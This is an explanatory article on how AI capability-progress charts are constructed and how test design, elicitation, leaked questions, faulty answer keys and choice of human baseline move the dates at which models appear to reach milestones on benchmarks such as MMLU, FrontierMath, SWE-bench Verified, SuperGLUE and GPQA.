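# How AI capability-progress charts are made, and how well they date capability milestones

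## What a capability-progress chart shows

A capability-progress chart plots how well AI systems perform over time. The horizontal axis shows time, the vertical axis shows some measure of ability, each dot represents one system, and a curve rises from left to right. Most of these charts now cover language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Research groups, AI companies and newspapers publish these charts, and readers use them to date milestones, such as the year by which AI could answer exam questions as well as a specialist, or the year by which it will write as well as a professional.

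The simplest capability-progress charts track scores on a single test. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) does this for a hard mathematics test, using data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects tests of AI models. Charts that cover more years or more skills need more complicated methods, and each added step can introduce errors in the dates.

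### The parts of a chart

A small chart of exam results can be shown as a table. The one below gives the scores of four OpenAI models on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions from 2020 on subjects such as history, genetics, astronomy and international law. The scores come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026).

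| Year | Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 88.7% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 90.2% |

A model's score depends on the tasks, here the exam questions, and on a rule for scoring the answers. A fixed set of tasks and its scoring rule make up a benchmark, which researchers give to many AI models to compare their results. A reading-comprehension benchmark, for example, has passages, questions about each passage, and a list of answers that count as right. Translation is harder to score because a sentence can have many good translations. One common formula, BLEU, counts how many short runs of words a model's translation shares with a human translator's.

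An MMLU score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, so a chart maker can plot it directly on the vertical axis. Only part of that scale is usable, because guessing among the four options earns 25% and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Given those errors, Lee puts the highest score possible without cheating at about 93%.

A reference line runs across the chart. It usually marks a human baseline, which is the score that a particular group of people got on the benchmark, or an estimate of the score they would get. The height of the line depends on which group is chosen. On a law exam, for example, first-year students, practising lawyers and members of the public would get different scores.

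Each dot also needs a date. GPT-2, which scored 32.4% on MMLU, came out in 2019, before the test existed, so its dot could go at the year of the model or the year of the test. The curve usually follows the frontier, the highest level any model has reached by a given date. It steps up when a model sets a record and stays flat when a weaker one appears. Chart makers who want a trend fit a smooth line instead, which may reach a given level some months before or after any model did.

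People mostly use the chart to date a milestone, a named level of capability such as matching expert translators. The chart gives a crossing date, which is when the plotted level first passes the line chosen for the milestone. On the MMLU table, a line at 86% gives 2023, a line at 88% gives 2024, and a line at 90% gives 2025. Raising the line four points moves the date by two years because the curve has become nearly flat.

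A milestone's name also tends to cover more than the test behind it. Most benchmarks, as Lee observes, consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily checked answers, while much paid work involves other people, shifting goals and disagreement about whether the job was done well. For example, "expert translation" could mean scoring high on a few thousand separate sentences or doing a translator's whole job.

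### How a benchmark wears out

The flat stretch at the top of the MMLU table is a sign of saturation. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, close enough that the differences could be due to chance, and AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

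Much harder tests can also quickly stop separating the best models. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by mathematicians, in November 2024, when older mathematics tests no longer separated the best models well. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a top level, Tier 4, with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending some weeks turning a question from their own field into one a computer could mark. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run computer code, and must then submit a short program that returns the answer. Each problem is scored as one point or zero.

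When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 problems out of 41, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after it opened.

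The number of private problems fell from 48 to 41 along the way. After OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, Epoch AI used two AI models to flag doubtful problems and had mathematicians check them. On 12 June 2026 it released a second version, which corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and dropped 7. So 19 of the original 50 were faulty, and a model that reasoned correctly about one of them could get no credit. The 5% and 38% scores are from the old version and the 97.6% is from the new one, so some of the increase may come from corrections to the test. The corrections can't explain most of it, because by the time of the launch AI models had solved only three Tier 4 problems between them, over all attempts. Excluding all 19 faulty problems, that is at most 3 of 31, or about 10%.

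Saturation is also something one can measure. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, took the five best scores on each of 60 language benchmarks and compared the spread between them with the spread that luck would produce. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), with R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, as fractions, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, roughly the gap to expect from chance:

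SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

Here n is the number of questions. The formula uses √n instead of the textbook n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. An index near 1 means that the differences between the top models' scores are within the noise, and an index near 0 means that the test still separates the models. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, the range that Akhtar and colleagues call high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

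OpenAI's scores for Astra and its rivals provide two examples of how the formula works. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the five best scores range from 93.7% to 96.0%, giving an index of about 0.93. On Tier 4, the five scores range from 73.2% to 97.6%, giving an index of only about 0.18. By this measure Tier 4 is not saturated, since it still separates Astra from the models behind it. But a model better than Astra could solve at most one more problem. That hardly matters for comparing the models of September 2026, but it leaves a progress chart almost no room to show improvement by later models.

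Akhtar and colleagues point out that a benchmark can still measure differences between models after they pass the human baseline. Scores can also cluster far below the ceiling, which the same researchers call stagnation, and a new kind of model may later spread them out again.

### Scales that outlast a single test

A single benchmark gives a readable curve only between the floor, where nearly every model fails, and the ceiling, where every good model passes. Epoch AI says benchmarks usually take one to three years to reach that ceiling, or saturate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, say it takes years or even months. In March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* already described many new language benchmarks as heading quickly for saturation.

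Replacing a test that models have nearly maxed out with a harder one leaves room to measure further progress, but the new scores can't simply continue the old curve. In early 2025 MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at its release scored 13.4%. That same year GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU. The scores differ because the new exam is harder, not because models lost ability, but a chart maker can't tell from these two scores how much harder it is, or where to place a model that took only one of the tests on a chart of both.

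To cover more than a couple of years, chart makers have to combine many tests or find another unit, and they set the vertical scale in four main ways. They may plot scores relative to humans, as in Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), which puts people at 0 and the first AI result at −100. They may build an index from many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on one scale of general capability. They may use human working time, as METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, does when it measures how long the tasks a model can manage would take a skilled person. For essays, translations and other work without an answer key, they may use human judgement, either votes between two answers or ratings by experts.

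### Ranking models, dating the past and dating the future

People may use a chart to show that one model is better than another, that AI reached a certain level in a given year, or that it will reach a certain level by a later year. These claims need quite different evidence.

Ranking two models is the least demanding use of a capability-progress chart, because both take the same test under the same conditions and the comparison needs neither a human baseline nor a date. An error in the answer key will often lower both scores by about the same amount. But the order depends on the test. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall ECI, but trails it by 164 to 167 on a version built from software-engineering benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra's 57.2% was the lowest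 of the four scores that OpenAI published, with the other three between 63.6% and 65.0%.

To work out when AI reached a level of capability, one has to define that level, find out how well each earlier model could really perform, and give each model a date. Reports of individual successes are poor evidence for this. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that people announce AI solutions to open mathematical problems but not the failures, and that nobody has systematically tried different models on the same problems, so it is unclear when models first became able to produce such proofs. They instead test every model on a fixed list of 68 problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 3% of them and the four other models solved none. Repeating such a test on each new model could show when the ability arrived.

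A capability-progress chart needs a definition of success. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. A chart maker who counts a problem as solved once any run has solved it will show models reaching a given score earlier than one who takes the score from a single run.

Predicting when AI will reach a future milestone requires all of this, plus an assumption about how the curve continues. In April 2026, Timothy Lee assumed that METR's task length would keep doubling every six or seven months, and projected week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. Such a projection can be wrong about the starting level, the pace, or whether the pace will hold. A new benchmark has no curve to extend, so forecasters must rely mostly on how hard the problems look. Epoch AI once wrote on its page of sample Tier 4 problems that some of the tier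 might remain unsolved by AI for decades, but by September 2026 AI models had solved every problem that remained in the tier.

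## How testing choices change a model's score

GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU depends on both the model and how OpenAI tested it. A tester decides how to word the questions, how long the model may work on them, how many tries it gets and what counts as a right answer. Each decision can move a score by several points, enough to shift a milestone's date on a chart by a year or more.

### From a question to a percentage

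A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by choosing one token at a time. To run MMLU, a tester sends the model a prompt containing a question and four options marked A to D. The standard prompt puts five solved questions before the new one to show the model that it should answer with a single letter. A program compares each letter with the answer key, and the model's score is the percentage of matches across all 57 subjects.

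The number of solved examples in the prompt can change a model's score. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4 with ten examples. Google tested the same model with one example and got 92.3%, according to its technical report *Gemini* (2023). Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two companies' tests.

A tester can also ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The model chooses each token based on the text so far, including its own written steps, so it can work out an intermediate result and then use it. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 from 2024, to do this without being asked.

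Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance. It includes giving the model solved examples, having it write out its reasoning, and setting how many attempts it gets, which tools it has and how much computation it can use.

### Attempts, votes and budgets

Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so a model may answer the same question differently each time. If it has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, that is also its chance of earning the point when the tester allows only one. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts the problem as solved when any of them succeeds, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the tester instead scores only the most common of the ten answers, the model can still earn the point when its wrong answers are all different, but it will usually miss it when it keeps making the same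 mistake.

Voting needs no answer key, so a user could do it too. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds reflects practical use only when someone can recognise the right answer, for instance by running a program or checking a proof.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* gives o1's results on the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for strong high-school mathematics students. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 11.1 problems, or 74%. Taking the consensus of 64 attempts raised the average to 12.5 problems, or 83%. When a trained scoring function chose the best of 1,000 attempts, o1 averaged 13.9 problems, or 93%. OpenAI notes that 13.9 would place o1 among the top 500 students in the United States. If a chart used this score to date that milestone, the date would apply to o1 with 1,000 attempts per problem and a scoring function to choose among them.

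For longer tasks, the tester also has to choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in many steps. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the model has to fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects by changing the projects' code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup in which the model runs a command or edits a file, sees the result, and decides what to do next. The model may use up to 2 million tokens, with a larger allowance for rereading earlier text. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history, because the model could otherwise look up the human fix.

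On 12 February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, computing environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It retested the key models and now shows only the new results by default. A chart that joined the old scores to the new ones would have shown a jump in February 2026 caused by the new test setup. Scaffolds also affect METR's task-length measurements.

Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in the time and computing they use. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmark of visual puzzles, reported in *OpenAI o1 Results* that o1-preview was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet but took about ten times as long. It concluded that a comparison of such models has to include the computing they use.

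### Gemini Ultra and the expert line

In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra was the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04%, just above the 89.8% that MMLU's creators had estimated for human experts.

Google got that score with a new method. The model writes 32 chains of reasoning for each question, and each chain ends in an answer. If enough of the chains agree, the majority answer counts. If they don't, the tester ignores all 32 and uses the answer the model gives straight away, without reasoning. Google tuned the required level of agreement separately for each model, on a part of the benchmark set aside for that purpose. The *Gemini* report gives enough scores to separate the parts of the method:

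| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt with five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Google's comparison: straight answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains, majority answer | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 chains, straight answer if they disagree | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Voting over 32 chains of thought raised Gemini Ultra's score by only one point. Using the model's direct answer when the chains disagreed added another five, but this step did not raise GPT-4's score. In its text, Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with the previous record of 86.4%, which GPT-4 had set on a standard prompt with five examples. Gemini Ultra scored 2.7 points below GPT-4 on that prompt, and led by about the same amount when both models used Google's method.

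If a chart maker uses Google's method for every model, the crossing date stays in December 2023, since GPT-4 falls short of the line. If each model gives one answer per question, the date moves to June 2024 or later. In There's AI For That's *MMLU*, a public list of scores, the first model to pass 89.8% without Google's method is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 90.4% on 20 June 2024. The list records this as standard prompting with no examples, but its labels are unreliable. It describes Gemini Ultra's 90.0% as an ordinary chain-of-thought score and leaves out the 32 samples, so Claude may also have written out its reasoning before answering. The only other model above the line is GPT-4.1, with 90.2% in April 2025, for which the list gives no method.

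With the same benchmark and the same expert line, the crossing date is six months later using Claude's score and sixteen months later using GPT-4.1's. More elicitation makes the crossing date earlier. Which date is right depends on whether the milestone refers to what a model can do with every available aid or what a user gets from a single question.

### All-or-nothing scoring and sudden jumps

On some benchmarks, scores stay near the floor through several generations of models and then climb steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This definition concerns size, but newer models have often been larger, so a jump with size can also appear as a jump on a chart of scores over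 time.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the scoring rule creates much of the suddenness. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the answer earns a point only when every token is right, and errors are independent, the expected score is

A ≈ p^L

A more gradual rule counts the wrong tokens, of which there are on average L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer the two rules give:

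| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |

A 15-point gain in per-token accuracy raises the score by 49 points. At lower accuracy, gains barely change the score. A model that gets half its tokens right produces a perfect answer about once in a thousand tries, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test and appear to have no ability.

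Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family by having the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when answers were four or five digits long. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance on the all-or-nothing rule. The researchers acknowledge that errors in neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

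They also reviewed the sudden abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, one for exact text matches and one for multiple choice. Google's LaMDA models showed sudden gains on some of the multiple-choice tasks, but those gains disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

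The explanation doesn't work for every benchmark. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so there are no token probabilities to multiply together, and changing the scoring rule doesn't smooth the curve. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' MMLU performance during training using accuracy, the probability given to the right option and the Brier score. All three measures began to improve only once the model's average error in predicting its training text had fallen below a certain level.

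*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into two separate groups even under a continuous scoring rule, the model's largest error on any single token. An average over such models may rise smoothly even though each model either learns the skill or doesn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the scoring rule explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

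The scoring rule affects the date a chart gives for a milestone, whether or not a sudden jump in the score reflects a real jump in ability. A model with 90% per-token accuracy scores 90% on single tokens, but it needs about 99% per-token accuracy to score 90% on whole ten-token answers. All-or-nothing scoring therefore gives a later date and less warning beforehand. It can still be the right rule, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, but plotting the more gradual score as well helps chart makers see a milestone coming.

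### Leaked questions

A model's training text, much of it from the web, may include benchmark questions and their answers. This is called contamination, and it can raise a score without making the model better at new questions of the same kind.

A little extra training on material related to a benchmark can raise a model's score substantially. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 87.8% on HellaSwag with ten examples in the prompt. Google then trained it for about a hundred more steps on website extracts matching HellaSwag's training questions, which are separate from the questions used for scoring. Its score rose to 96.0% with only one example in the prompt, moving it from well below GPT-4's reported 95.3% to just above it. Google published the lower figure as its benchmark result and left out another benchmark, LAMBADA, because it had found problems with leaked data.

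Developers look for leaks by comparing training material with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items for shared passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. The last check matters because a reworded question may share no run of words with the original. *Soft Contamination* studies such duplicates and notes that they may also help a model with other questions from the same benchmark that have no duplicate in the training data.

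When test questions leak into training data, models appear to cross score thresholds earlier than they should. This bias can grow as a benchmark ages, because people have more time to copy and discuss its questions in text that later models train on.

### Training for the format

A developer can raise a model's score without leaked questions by training it on the kind of task the benchmark uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 models with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained after it, when developers had begun to mention such training in their reports. For the same amount of computing in the main training run, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of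 school mathematics problems.

The researchers then gave every model the same additional training. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. After this training, the gap between older and newer models was half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from chance. The older models had improved far more, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

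Two further experiments suggest that the cause was the question format rather than leaked questions. In the first, giving only the older models the extra training produced gaps of 9 and 22 points, similar to the original ones. The second changed how the questions were asked. On ARC, a set of school science questions, testers normally don't show the model a list of options, but check which answer it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Older and newer models did equally well on that version. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models led by 12 points on the same questions. On MMLU, removing the lettered options almost eliminated the newer models' lead.

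This extra training also affects the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly. Before it, models scored above chance on MMLU only if they had been trained with at least about 10²² arithmetic operations. After 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at around 6 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly twenty times less computing, and the curve was smoother. Many of the smaller models apparently already knew some of the answers but couldn't handle the test's format.

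Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this kind of training acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and their comparison does not rule out real progress from larger training runs. But after the adjustment, the improvement since November 2023 for a given amount of computing was only about one-sixth as large.

The effect on a crossing date depends on the milestone. If the milestone is knowing the material MMLU covers, the chart's date may be too late, because older models knew more than their scores showed. If it is a broader ability, such as advising people as an expert would, practice with multiple-choice questions makes the date too early. In either case, a trend line through both older and newer models will be too steep, and a forecast from it will put the next milestone too early unless the practice effect keeps growing.

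### Wrong answer keys

Faulty questions limit how high a model can score. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) measures the problem in MMLU by manually reviewing a sample of its questions, labelling the type of each error and looking up the original source where possible. It also finds that the benchmark is hard to correct automatically, even with those labels.

If 6.5% of the questions are faulty, as Lee reports, a model that earns nothing on them has to answer 96% of the sound ones correctly to reach the expert line of 89.8%. A model that gets a quarter of the faulty ones by luck still needs 94%. Wrong answer keys therefore delay the date when models cross the line. If the line is above the highest score that correct answers can earn, a model that hasn't seen the key never crosses it.

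A benchmark's ceiling is hard to spot from the curve alone. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* reports that the company has stopped testing new models on MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, because scores have saturated. The three best models there, all from Anthropic, score between 91.5% and 92.4%. Someone has to read the remaining questions to tell whether the models share a weakness or the questions are bad.

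### SWE-bench Verified, where the errors pull both ways

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI examined whether the models or the problems explained the small gain. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work and that developers should stop reporting them.

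OpenAI engineers audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The benchmark scores a fix by running hidden tests on the changed code. In 35.5% of the audited problems, those tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that didn't appear in the problem description. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

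OpenAI chose these problems because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems are sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

OpenAI also found that models' training data had included some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems.

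Faulty tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, so it's unclear whether a crossing date from SWE-bench Verified is too early or too late. Leaked solutions matter more at high scores. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. To reach 85%, it would also have to pass some of the faulty ones, which is easier if it has seen the original fix.

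## The human line and where a model crosses it

Google measured Gemini Ultra against a human-expert score on one benchmark, MMLU. Our World in Data publishes the best-known chart comparing AI with people. It plots test scores from twelve benchmarks on one scale, with human performance as a horizontal line at zero. Each benchmark's curve starts at −100 and climbs, and readers take the year it passes zero as the year AI matched people at that skill. The data run from 1998 to 2023, so the chart leaves out every reasoning model.

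### How the chart places a score

The data and the scaling rule come from Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 post by Douwe Kiela and three co-authors. It updates a figure in *Dynabench* (2021), a paper that introduced a platform for benchmarks that people keep renewing. In Our World in Data's units, the rule is

position = 100 × (score − human) / (human − first score)

The first score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. It gets −100, a score equal to the human baseline gets 0, and a score halfway between them gets −50.

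A unit on this scale therefore equals a different number of points on each benchmark. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019, people scored 18.3 points higher than the first system, so one unit is 0.18 points. On MMLU the starting gap was 40.9 points, so one unit is 0.41 points. If models gain ten points on both, the SuperGLUE curve rises more than twice as far.

Each benchmark also stands for a whole domain. Our World in Data reviewed what each one tests and gave it a general name, such as "Predictive reasoning" for HellaSwag and "Nuanced language interpretation" for SuperGLUE. It gave the name "Language understanding" to GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. GLUE is a collection of nine tasks, and most of them involve classifying a sentence or comparing two. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), GLUE's creators presented it as a way to evaluate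 general-purpose language understanding, and researchers came to treat it as a general marker of progress. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a response to a headline in *Nature*, objects that claims of AI beating humans rest on particular benchmarks, and the objection applies to every curve on the chart.

### SuperGLUE, worked through

SuperGLUE has eight tasks in English, and its overall score is the average of their scores. One task is to choose which of two events more likely caused a third, and another is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, put human performance at 89.8. Their best system, a version of Google's BERT with extra training on related material, scored 71.5.

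Google and Microsoft passed the human score within a day of each other in January 2021. According to Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, Google's T5 + Meena reached 90.2 on 5 January, and Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3 the next day. Microsoft combined several DeBERTa models to get 90.3, and reported that a single one scored 89.9. The table shows where the formula places these systems, first with the published human score and then with a score two points higher.

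| System | Score | Position, people at 89.8 | Position, people at 91.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system in 2019 | 71.5 | −100 | −100 |
| DeBERTa, single model | 89.9 | +0.5 | −9.4 |
| T5 + Meena | 90.2 | +2.2 | −7.9 |
| DeBERTa, combined models | 90.3 | +2.7 | −7.4 |

With the higher human score, there is no crossing in January 2021, and only a later system could have crossed the line. If the human score were two points lower, T5, a Google model from 2019 that scored 89.3, would have crossed first, at least a year earlier.

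The single DeBERTa model beat the human score by 0.1 points. One of the eight tasks has only 146 test questions, each worth about 0.09 points on the overall score, so the lead is equivalent to roughly one question on that task.

### How far off the human score could be

An error of two points is small for a human baseline like SuperGLUE's. Wang and colleagues took the human scores for four tasks from earlier papers. For the other four, they hired crowd workers, people who do small paid jobs online, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023; NLU is natural language understanding) examined how each score was produced and found that people and systems had mostly answered different questions. Systems took the full test, while the crowd workers answered 100 questions per task.

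On BoolQ, a task with yes-or-no questions about a passage, those 100 questions were 3% of the test. People got 89% of them right, with a standard error of about three points because the sample was so small. An error of that size on BoolQ alone would shift the overall score by 0.4 points, four times the single DeBERTa model's lead.

The tasks also differ in how they combine several people's answers into one score. Most use the answer that most of the workers gave. The word-meaning task uses the average of the workers' individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. If five people each had an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Scoring the word-meaning task by majority would then add 14 points to the task and 1.8 points to the overall human score, raising it to 91.6. No system of January 2021 would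 have passed that score. The real gain would be smaller, because people tend to get the same questions wrong.

Some answers counted as human errors are correct answers that the answer key marks wrong. In one reading-comprehension item, the key accepts "Mass of the object" as a cause of changes in motion but rejects "The object's mass". A careful reader who selects both loses credit, while a system trained on similar items may learn the pattern behind the key's choices. People got every part of a question right only 51.9% of the time on this task.

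Declerck and colleagues also suspect that low pay reduced effort. Workers on one task earned about $3.60 an hour, while SuperGLUE paid its workers $23.75. Nobody reran the tasks at higher pay, so this remains a guess. Other choices raised the human score. SuperGLUE gave crowd workers a practice round and kept only those who did at least as well as the median.

SuperGLUE has ten parts, including two diagnostic tests that don't count toward its average score. By 2023 the best systems beat the human score on six of the ten. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either that systems had superhuman language understanding or that people were still better. The chart's January 2021 date therefore marks when systems passed one particular estimate of screened crowd workers' performance.

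### Crowd workers and experts on MMLU

On MMLU, the human score depends far more on which people it represents than on measurement error. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives two human scores. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, less than ten points above random guessing, while the researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%.

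No group of experts took the test to produce that second number. Many MMLU questions come from practice material for real exams, so Hendrycks and colleagues looked up how well people at the 95th percentile did on those exams, meaning people who outscored 95% of the other candidates. On the US medical licensing exam, for example, such a candidate gets about 87% right. Where they could find no figure, they made what they call an educated guess, and then they combined the subjects. (SuperGLUE's human score is also 89.8, by coincidence.)

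The word "expert" fits MMLU's professional subjects better than its high-school ones, because a top candidate in a high-school psychology exam is a good student rather than a psychologist.

Models had already passed the crowd workers by the time MMLU was published. In the paper that introduced it, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained to answer questions, scored 48.9%. GPT-2, from 2019, had fallen just short at 32.4%. Models did not cross the expert line until December 2023 or mid-2024, depending on how their answers were elicited. By 12 September 2024, crossing it no longer required sampling many answers per question, since OpenAI's o1-preview scored 92.3% with one attempt at each. So AI matched people on MMLU in 2020 or about three to four years later, depending on whether "people" means crowd workers or experts.

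Our World in Data's formula doesn't work with the lower of these two lines. If people score 34.5% and the first system scores 48.9%, the denominator is negative. The formula then puts the first system at −100, even though it beat the people, and puts better models even lower. Contextual AI's version divides by the absolute value of the gap, which puts the first system at +100, so the curve starts above the human line. This kind of chart therefore works only if the chosen group of people outscores the first AI system on each benchmark.

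### Three expert scores for one science test

Several scores for "experts" circulate for GPQA, the source of the GPQA Diamond questions. The full benchmark has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the usual human figures. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors the experts identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average with full access to the web.

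Those figures are for all 448 questions. Models are usually tested on the Diamond subset of 198, which keeps questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Choosing questions this way raises the score of the experts whose answers were used to choose them, so a fair baseline needs new experts. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* nevertheless applies the 65% figure to Diamond.

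OpenAI recruited a new group of people with PhDs for its o1 announcement in September 2024. They scored just under 70% on Diamond, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. With one attempt per question, GPT-4o scored 50.6%, o1-preview 73.3% and o1 77.3%. OpenAI called o1 the first model to surpass human experts on the benchmark, but said this didn't make it more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects.

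The next table lists the human scores on both benchmarks and the models that passed them. For GPQA's three expert lines, the models come from OpenAI's comparison.

| Human line | Height | First model above it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, crowd workers | 34.5% | GPT-3 and UnifiedQA, 2020 |
| MMLU, expert estimate | 89.8% | Gemini Ultra, December 2023, with 32 samples; otherwise mid-2024 |
| GPQA, skilled non-experts | 34% | GPT-4, 2023, with 39% |
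| GPQA, experts on the full set | 65% | o1-preview, September 2024 |
| GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's experts | just under 70% | o1-preview, September 2024 |
| GPQA, experts after discounting errors | 74% | o1, September 2024 |

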